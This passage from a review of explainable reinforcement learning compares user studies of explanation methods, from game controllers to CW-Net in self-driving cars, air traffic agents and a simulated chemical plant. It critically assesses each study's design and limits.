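The thesis also describes an earlier survey, in which 26 student volunteers gave their opinions of five explanations of controllers for Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The explanations were a clip of a similar past moment, a clip of a "skill" (a stretch of play that a program had picked out as a unit), a skill clip with a written note about the skill, and two kinds of saliency map. On a five-point scale, the annotated skill clips averaged 4.0, the similar moments 3.5, the plain skill clips 3.3 and both kinds of saliency map 2.5.

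Towers also asked the volunteers to choose between pairs of explanations, and they always preferred the annotated clips to the saliency maps. Fewer than 26 volunteers may have answered these questions, because the percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of a sixth, which 26 people could not have produced.

The volunteers never had to use the explanations, and Towers acknowledges that the survey can't show which one was effective. There is also a reason to doubt the ratings. When Towers compared the program's skills in Breakout with skills labelled by hand, most of the program's lacked a distinctive sequence of actions. People still rated the skill clips above the saliency maps, which may be because they liked watching the controller play.

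### Adding details to a summary

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding saliency maps makes a policy summary more useful. They divided 133 people into four groups, who watched summaries of three Ms. Pac-Man controllers. One controller had learned from the normal score, one had earned points only for power pills, and one had received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips, chosen either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the algorithm that looks for important and varied moments. Two of the groups also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the clips.

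For each controller, people selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones. They also made three comparisons, each time choosing the better of two controllers.

| Clips | Saliency map | Score for objects | Better controller chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
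| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips significantly affected the object scores, with or without maps. It also helped people choose the better controller, but this effect was significant only in the groups without maps. The maps had no significant effect on either task. People who saw maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the controllers' strategies, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.088). Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps.

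Septon and colleagues suspected that saliency maps were the wrong detail to add and that video made them hard to study, so they used still images with *reward bars*. These bars split each Q-value by purpose, much as CrystalBox does for computer networks. For a car on a motorway, they showed how much reward the controller expected from speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. The controller added up these amounts to choose its actions, so the bars are a pre-hoc explanation.

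This experiment also had four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, with or without bars. The analysis covered 127 people who watched the motorway and 159 who watched Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, they had to say which one the controller valued more.

The bars improved accuracy significantly in both settings, including the motorway, where HIGHLIGHTS had made no significant difference. Combining the bars with HIGHLIGHTS was not significantly better than combining them with random moments, though it may have helped when a controller's priorities were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone.

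The groups with bars did better even though they saw less of the controllers' behaviour, in stills instead of clips. But participants were asked which reward the controller valued more, and the bars nearly showed the answer. Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. The bars improved accuracy but not satisfaction, so, as in the goal-guessing experiment, participants' opinions were not a reliable guide to how well an explanation worked.

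Another combination worked better in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), where people had to identify controllers' preferences from reward bars, from a view of what would have followed a different action, or from both. They did better than guessing with either explanation alone, and significantly better still with both. But when the moments shown were merely frequent ones, people with only one explanation did not always do better than guessing.

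### The same people, two rankings

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an explanation's success depends on the task people are given. The researchers recruited 124 participants, mostly students, none with training in AI. A controller in a simple strategy game attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the controller did. Depending on their group, they were also shown saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the controller made its decisions.

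The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The two explanations also seemed to draw attention to different things. The controller wrongly predicted penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the controller behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

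The predictions did not follow this ranking. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, the controller attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People could guess this from a simple rule, but some of those with maps and bars tried to take everything into account and predicted wrongly. At other points, where the controller made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over all 14 points would have hidden these differences.

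### Letting people ask for clips

People watching a fixed summary can't follow up a suspicion. Amitai and colleagues tested whether letting people search for clips helps them find faults. Eight students searched with ASQ-IT's menus, while five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a fixed order, so the experiment compared two ways of choosing clips.

The controller drove normally until its car was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen. From then on, its goal was to crash. The students watched two videos of the fault, suggested what had triggered it, and then used their system to check. They earned three points for an exact answer and one point for a partly correct answer. Before using the system, they could also earn two points for including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

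The average score of the ASQ-IT users rose from 1.0 to 1.9, while that of the students with fixed clips fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the five students with fixed clips had suggested the right trigger at the start, but three of them gave it up for a vaguer answer. They could not search for a counterexample, and one remarked that even a hundred more videos of the same behaviour would not have helped. The ASQ-IT users also needed fewer videos, 30 on average compared with 47.

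The change in scores makes the advantage look larger than it was, because the groups started so far apart and finished half a point apart. The test also favoured ASQ-IT because its menus contained the exact conditions that triggered the fault, lane 2 and the position of the other car. If the trigger had been the car's speed, the students could not have searched for it. Several people who tried the system in an earlier study had asked to be able to search by speed.

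### How far the results generalise

Each result comes from a particular combination of task, display and method, so the results don't show that, in general, clips are best for finding out a controller's goal or reward bars for finding out its priorities.

A method can also do well on one task and fail on a closely related one. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used altered game screens to show what would have made a controller act differently. The images helped people understand the strategies of different controllers, but did not help them choose a suitable controller for a given job. People were also dissatisfied with the images.

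The explanations also differ in how much information they give. Participants in the goal-guessing experiment got either a video or a single sentence, so it's not surprising that the sentence didn't do better. Boggess and colleagues found a similar gain in a second experiment, where people predicted whether and when teams of robots would do a task. They attribute the improvement to details that the older method left out, such as how the robots depended on one another. Those details are a good reason to prefer the new explanation, but the result doesn't show that its form is better.

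The explanations also differ in how they are displayed. Some participants in the goal-guessing experiment said they did not understand the reward chart, and others complained that the sentence about the next action had Ms. Pac-Man moving into a wall. Better instructions might have changed which of the two ranked higher.

One implementation can't represent a whole kind of explanation, either. The clips in that experiment came from a program that searched for similar moments after the action had been chosen, whereas the prototypes in PW-Net help to choose it. PW-Net's still pictures might have done much worse at revealing a goal. The reward chart was also only one way to explain behaviour over time. People might have done better with a forecast such as "a ghost will probably catch it within ten steps", which requires no knowledge of rewards.

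The evidence on saliency maps is more consistent. The experiments by Towers, Huber, Anderson and their colleagues used three ways of computing them, and maps alone produced no clear benefit in any of the three. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested a fourth type, which marked whole objects, and found that it helped people predict what a Pac-Man controller would do no more than plain screenshots did. All four experiments used games, but the similar results across four types of map make it less likely that a poor implementation was to blame.

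### When good qualities conflict

Designers can't simply combine the best features of each kind, because improving an explanation in one respect often makes it worse in another.

More examples give better coverage but take longer to study. Suppose one in 20 clips of the tank shows a surge. Five random clips have a 23% chance of including one, and it takes 45 clips to raise that chance to 90%. If each clip lasts ten seconds, the viewing time goes from 50 seconds to seven and a half minutes, which is practical for a developer but too long for an operator in the middle of a shift.

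Showing people several kinds of explanation at once creates a similar burden. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, people with both maps and bars took longer at every decision than the sum of the separate delays for maps and bars would predict. They also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had at least eight minutes for each decision. Letting people search for clips may help, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

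Smoothing makes an explanation steadier but can make it slower to show a change. Huber and colleagues blended each saliency map into the next because people in a pilot study had complained of flicker. The controller made a decision only every fourth frame, so the blended maps in between didn't match any decision. Blending the maps live would also delay the display.

A delay of a few frames does no harm in a game, but it would matter at the tank. Suppose the display shows a new reason only after the program has output it for two steps in a row. Even if the program is always right, the display will first show the surge as the reason at step 6, one step after the valve has opened fully. It will still show the surge at step 8, when the valve has half closed and the operator most needs to know why.

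One compromise is to change the displayed reason only when the valve moves. This would remove the flicker at step 6 in the earlier example of unreliable labels, without delaying any of the three real changes. But the display would miss any change of reason that doesn't move the valve, such as the level passing 70% during a surge.

A summary with fewer regimes is easier to learn but leaves out exceptions, as the tank's three-regime summary left out the early openings in a surge. Adding a regime for every exception doesn't help if nobody can remember them all when the alarm sounds. It would make more sense to keep the regimes where a wrong expectation could have serious consequences, however rare they are, and to leave the harmless exceptions to a reference document. Choosing those regimes requires judgement about the plant, and none of these experiments tested how people cope with such a selection.

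### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared all three kinds of explanation (past examples, accounts over time and summaries of overall behaviour) on one controller, and none recruited working operators. Towers and colleagues came closest. They tested an example and an account over time but no summary of the whole policy. A survey they cite found that only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study.

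The ranking could well be different in a control room. The clips did best among people who had never seen these controllers play, but an operator who has watched the same valve for months has already seen most of what a clip could show.

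## What has been shown with drivers, air traffic controllers and other operators?

Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional have tested a controller with explanations in a real car. A safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over if the software failed. The car ran CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a wrapper that describes a scene by named types of situation, whereas PW-Net compares it with stored examples.

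### How CW-Net picks a path

The *planner* is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go next. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, keep a trained planner's network frozen and replace the stage that makes the final choice:

1. The frozen layers turn the readings from the car's sensors into a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
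2. A new layer converts this list into a score for each of several named situations, or *concepts*, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. A new final stage uses the concept scores to rate the possible paths, and the car follows the best one.
4. A display shows the concept scores while the car drives.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the third step works. Suppose the car can either brake or drive on, and it takes the action with the higher rating. Driving on always rates 2, and the rating for braking is 3 times the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" plus 4 times the score for "close to cyclist". If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, braking rates 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.1, so the car brakes. If the first score drops to 0.2, braking rates only 1.0 and the car drives on. The display shows the same scores that determine the car's action, which is why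 Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls the explanations "causally faithful".

The team trained the new stages to recognise the concepts and to copy the original planner's decisions. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Its training data contained 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. In the 2024 preprint, the driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original planner's, so the readable final stage barely reduced average performance.

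The concept scores were much less accurate. The preprint reports that CW-Net caught 77% of real cases (its recall) and that 23% of its alarms were right (its precision). If these figures held for "close to cyclist" and the car was close to a cyclist in 100 scenes, CW-Net would flag 77 of them. It would also flag about 258 scenes with no cyclist nearby, so only 77 of its roughly 335 alarms would be right. Both figures depend on how high a score must be to count as an alarm, and a driver who sees the scores has to judge that alone.

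An explanation with low precision can still be faithful. If the planner wrongly registers a stopped vehicle and brakes, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains the braking even though no such vehicle is there. But the score may also rise for other reasons, such as a shadow, and the final stage will act on it whatever the cause. The display then shows the score that made the car brake under a name that is only sometimes accurate. This hardly matters to a driver who only wants to know that the car is about to brake, but an engineer who has to fix the fault needs to know what makes the score rise.

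### Three surprises on the test track

Tomov describes the planner in these tests as an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps, so surprises were likely. Once, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

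Removing the cone was stronger evidence against the driver's belief than the display was, because it tested the car itself. The display pointed to another possible cause, a phantom vehicle. The researchers could have confirmed this cause by using the wrapper to force the phantom's score down and watching whether the car drove on. Tomov attributes the phantom to the planner's past training data.

In another incident, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this to mean that the planner had allowed for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. Later analysis showed that the planner had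 chosen unsafe paths and that a separate backup system had overridden them and braked.

A low score is weak evidence by itself, because CW-Net's recall of 77% means it misses nearly a quarter of real cases. A score that stays low on every approach is more convincing, though the same flaw could cause the same miss each time. Only the later analysis established what had happened.

This incident also shows that a faithful explanation of the planner may not explain what the vehicle does. The planner ignored the cyclist, but the car still stopped because of the cyclist, since the backup system reacted to how close the car had come. A driver who relied on the display alone would have expected the car to drive on, but it stopped every time. The driver's caution was still right, because a planner that depends on emergency braking to avoid a collision has no backup if the braking fails. A better display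 would also show which system is controlling the brakes. The tank has the same problem if a mechanical float can open the valve when the level gets too high, because a faithful explanation of the network could then fail to account for the valve's position.

In the remaining incident, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net that ran in parallel with the decision, so the displayed concepts did not determine the car's path. They may still have described what the planner had detected, but they were a post-hoc explanation. The claim of causal faithfulness therefore applies to the main design but not to every explanation the driver saw.

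The track tests come closest to a supervisor's real job, and in the cyclist incident the explanation changed what the driver did. But the tests were demonstrations, with no control group that faced the same surprises without the display. A driver who sees a car do something odd several times might become more careful anyway.

### From doubting a belief to predicting the car

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated how far they agreed with a mistaken belief about why the car had acted. One such belief was that the traffic cone had made the car stop. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The researchers excluded one other situation from these results.

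The difference is large, but the task was easy for anyone who believed the display. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has an obvious reason to stop attributing the car's behaviour to the cone. That person may still be unable to predict where the car will stop next, or whether it will stop at all once the cone is gone.

The test also needs cases in which people's first guess is right, such as one where the cone does make the car stop. If the display lowers people's agreement from 5.46 to 3.37 there too, it has only made them doubt whatever seems obvious. Similarly, an explanation that makes people nervous leads them to flag safe runs as well as unsafe ones.

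The later studies asked people to predict behaviour, which is closer to what a supervisor has to do. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another analysed responses from 99 people and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People predicted behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News describes the improvement as significant and says that the scenes came from real driving in Las Vegas.

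A passenger could notice speed and steering without any explanation, so the result suggests that the concepts add to what people can already see. The nine experts are the only specialists in these online studies. They are few, and as Motional staff they may have known more about the planner than a safety driver at another company would.

In the recordings for the 99-person study, a human was driving the car, not the planner, though CW-Net could still show how the planner interpreted each scene. If the correct answer was what the car did next, participants were predicting a human driver's actions using a description of the traffic. "Approaching stopped vehicle" would help with that even if the planner would have driven straight on. The study is therefore more direct evidence that concepts help people follow events on the road than that people understood the planner. A supervisor benefits from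 both, but only understanding the planner helps in an incident like the one with the cyclist.

Drivers may not be able to use the display in time. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen, and that the researchers warn against distracting displays in production cars. They call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. A driver may have only a second or two to act, so a participant at home who correctly predicts a stop after studying the screen might, in the car, still be reading when the chance to act has passed. To test this, researchers would have to measure when drivers take over, and how often they do so unnecessarily, with and without the display.

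### Air traffic controllers and two agents with fixed rules

Air traffic controllers give aircraft instructions, called clearances, to change height or heading. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing computer agents that could propose clearances. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which controllers watched two of these agents manage a simulated block of airspace and said aloud what they thought of the agents.

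Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned control policy. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes both agents. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Some of its rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time spent below cruising height. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, and adjusts these with an evolutionary search until the routes are safe and efficient.

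The controllers saw a list of recent clearances and two kinds of explanation, which the researchers had chosen after talking to controllers. The first marked the *relevant aircraft*, which limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with a selected aircraft. The second showed the planned routes and was available only for Falcon.

Marking a single relevant aircraft helped the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious and in what way. Hawk had treated the aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". Aircraft at the same height have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the two were 10 miles apart, the faster one would need 25 minutes at that speed difference to close the gap to 5.

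The same display failed to explain another of Hawk's decisions, which was to keep giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers thought could have gone back to navigating for itself. They could see that this was poor practice but not why Hawk did it. Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance, so there was no plan to show them. Controllers can look through its past clearances and judge whether they are consistent with a plan, but an observer who does this may come to expect Hawk to carry out a plan that it doesn't have.

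Falcon had the opposite problem. A controller said that its display of complete plans was "a lot to interpret". The way Falcon chooses relevant aircraft probably makes this harder. It starts with the aircraft that constrain the selected one, then adds those that constrain them, and plans all their routes together. If A's best route conflicts with B's, and B's with C's, the display marks C as relevant to A even if A and C never come near each other. This accurately reflects how Falcon plans, but the observer has to work out the chain of conflicts to see why C matters. The controllers saw advantages in both displays.

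### Trust followed competence

The controllers did not trust an agent just because they could see what it was doing. One said they grew more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust an agent, and that an agent that behaves transparently and safely may still fall short of controllers' standards.

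Those standards require much more than keeping the minimum distance. According to Carvell and colleagues, trainees learn to arrange traffic so that aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. An agent that always acts just in time could keep every aircraft safe and still look incompetent to a professional. If a display made this behaviour easier to see, the controller would rightly trust the agent less.

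Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They don't report how many people took part, and no group watched the agents without the explanations. Controllers are experts at reading a radar screen and might have spotted some of the same mistakes from the clearances alone. The sessions also can't show whether trust was well calibrated, because that would require a separate measure of how well the agents performed.

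Carvell and colleagues developed such a measure by adapting NATS's basic training course so that instructors can assess computer agents much as they assess trainees. An instructor watches an agent in three simulations of 30 minutes each, marks its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and writes a report. A certified assessor then makes the final judgement. To check that the marks were consistent, the team had at least seven instructors independently assess each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Researchers could use these marks to test an explanation. If it works, controllers who see it should trust the agent less in the areas where instructors marked it down, and keep trusting it where the marks were good.

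The results may not apply to a learned controller. Hawk's rules identify the aircraft that pose a risk, and Falcon's routes are its actual plans, so the displays can show both directly. A neural network that picks one clearance at a time might not explicitly identify risky aircraft or plan routes. Its developers would have to infer which aircraft influenced it and predict what it would do next, and they could get either wrong. The controllers' comments are therefore better evidence of what information professionals want than of whether anyone can extract it from a trained network.

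### A learned agent, without the controllers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a network that steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading. The explanation is a bar chart that shows how much the highest Q-value would change if each input, such as the aircraft's position or the coordinates of the zone, changed slightly.

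Mehmeti and colleagues report that the zone's coordinates dominate the chart near the zone and that the distance to the target becomes more prominent later. They interpret this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. But the zone never moves in the environment they describe, so the network could not learn during training what a change in those coordinates would mean. A tall bar for the zone therefore can't show that the network uses the coordinates to avoid it. The network may have learned only which positions lead to a penalty.

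Another limitation is that the chart shows only what affects the forecast for the best action. An input can affect the forecasts for left and right turns equally without favouring either. To explain a left turn, the chart would need to show what affects the difference between those forecasts, which is what a controller would most want to know. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted the charts themselves and leave tests in realistic traffic to future work.

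### A control room staffed by students

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test advice that came partly from a learned controller. Their 47 participants were students, not operators, and had limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Each dealt with three failures, one each in a pressure control, a nitrogen supply and a temperature control. Both groups had the same on-screen procedures, and one also had a panel with the advice.

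The advice came from a decision model based on expert knowledge and a network trained by reinforcement learning. The decision model detected the fault, identified its cause and selected the steps to take. If a step required an exact setting, such as the flow of cooling water, the network supplied the number. The decision model also gave a range for each setting, and if the network's number fell outside it, the panel showed only the range. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't explain the network's number.

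People who had the advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and had fewer alarms. The plant's final condition was about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves on two other measures. They report better overall performance without advice in their results section, but with advice in their discussion. In both sections they report that advice lowered situational awareness, but in the abstract and conclusion they say it increased.

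The researchers measured performance, workload and situational awareness, tracked people's eyes and pulse, and asked them to rate how explainable the advice was. They did not ask anyone to predict what the network would recommend or to say when it might be wrong, so even consistent results would not have shown that anyone understood the controller. People who rated the advice as more explainable also tended to have better situational awareness. This could mean that understanding the advice helped them follow events, or that people who already understood the plant found the advice easier to follow.

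One of the measures counts any gap between a participant's setting and the network's as an error, which assumes that the network is right. Participants could therefore score well by following the advice without understanding it, and anyone who spotted a bad recommendation and ignored it would have scored badly. To test comprehension, researchers could include a few wrong recommendations and see whether people reject those and accept the rest. They would also need a group that saw the recommended number without the cause and the steps.

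Researchers can run experiments with experienced operators in a realistic setting. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* studied how people used a machine-learning recommender in a replica of a power-grid control room, with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers sought participants with substantial expertise in running a grid. Because of Covid restrictions, they tested one person at a time, so participants could not discuss doubtful recommendations with colleagues as operators normally would.

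### What EASA's requirements mean in practice

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sets objectives for an AI system based on who uses it and how much it does by itself. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) summarises EASA's three levels. At Level 1 the system assists a human, at Level 2 it works in a team with one, and at Level 3 it runs with little or no supervision. The paper places Project Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions while a human keeps some power to override them.

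The level of automation affects how much an explanation has to include. A controller who receives a proposed clearance needs only enough information to accept or reject it. Falcon's full plans might be too much to read for every proposal but necessary for supervising an agent that acts alone.

The experiments with drivers and controllers show that an explanation can have one of the qualities EASA asks for and lack another. CW-Net's labels are easy to understand, but a precision of 23% makes them unreliable descriptions of the road. The car produces them in real time, but that is not timely enough if the driver needs several seconds to interpret them. Falcon's plans are relevant to a controller's work but may be too detailed for a busy moment. Timeliness and the right level of detail both depend on what else the operator has to do, so a developer can't establish either by inspecting the software.

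### The studies compared

| Study | Who took part | Was the controller learned? | Task | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net, track tests (Kenny and colleagues; Tomov) | Safety driver | Yes | Supervise a car that stops unexpectedly | Explanations exposed wrong beliefs, and the driver took more care near a cyclist | A few incidents, no comparison group |
| CW-Net, preprint study (Kenny and colleagues) | 120 people online | Yes | Rate agreement with a wrong belief about the car | 3.37 with explanations, 5.46 without | Rejecting a belief is easier than predicting behaviour |
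| CW-Net, prediction study (The Rundown) | 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts online | Yes | Predict the car's behaviour | Better predictions | Few experts, all from the company |
| CW-Net, awareness study (The Rundown) | 99 people online | Yes, but it was not driving | Predict behaviour in recorded traffic | Better predictions than with speed and steering information | A human drove the car in the recordings |
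| Hawk and Falcon (Procter and colleagues) | Air traffic controllers | No (rules and optimisation) | Watch the agents and comment aloud | Controllers diagnosed errors, and trust followed competence | No comparison group or scored task |
| Formaldehyde plant (Abbas and colleagues) | 47 students | Partly | Handle plant faults with or without advice | Faster and more accurate responses, similar final condition of the plant | No test of whether people understood the controller |
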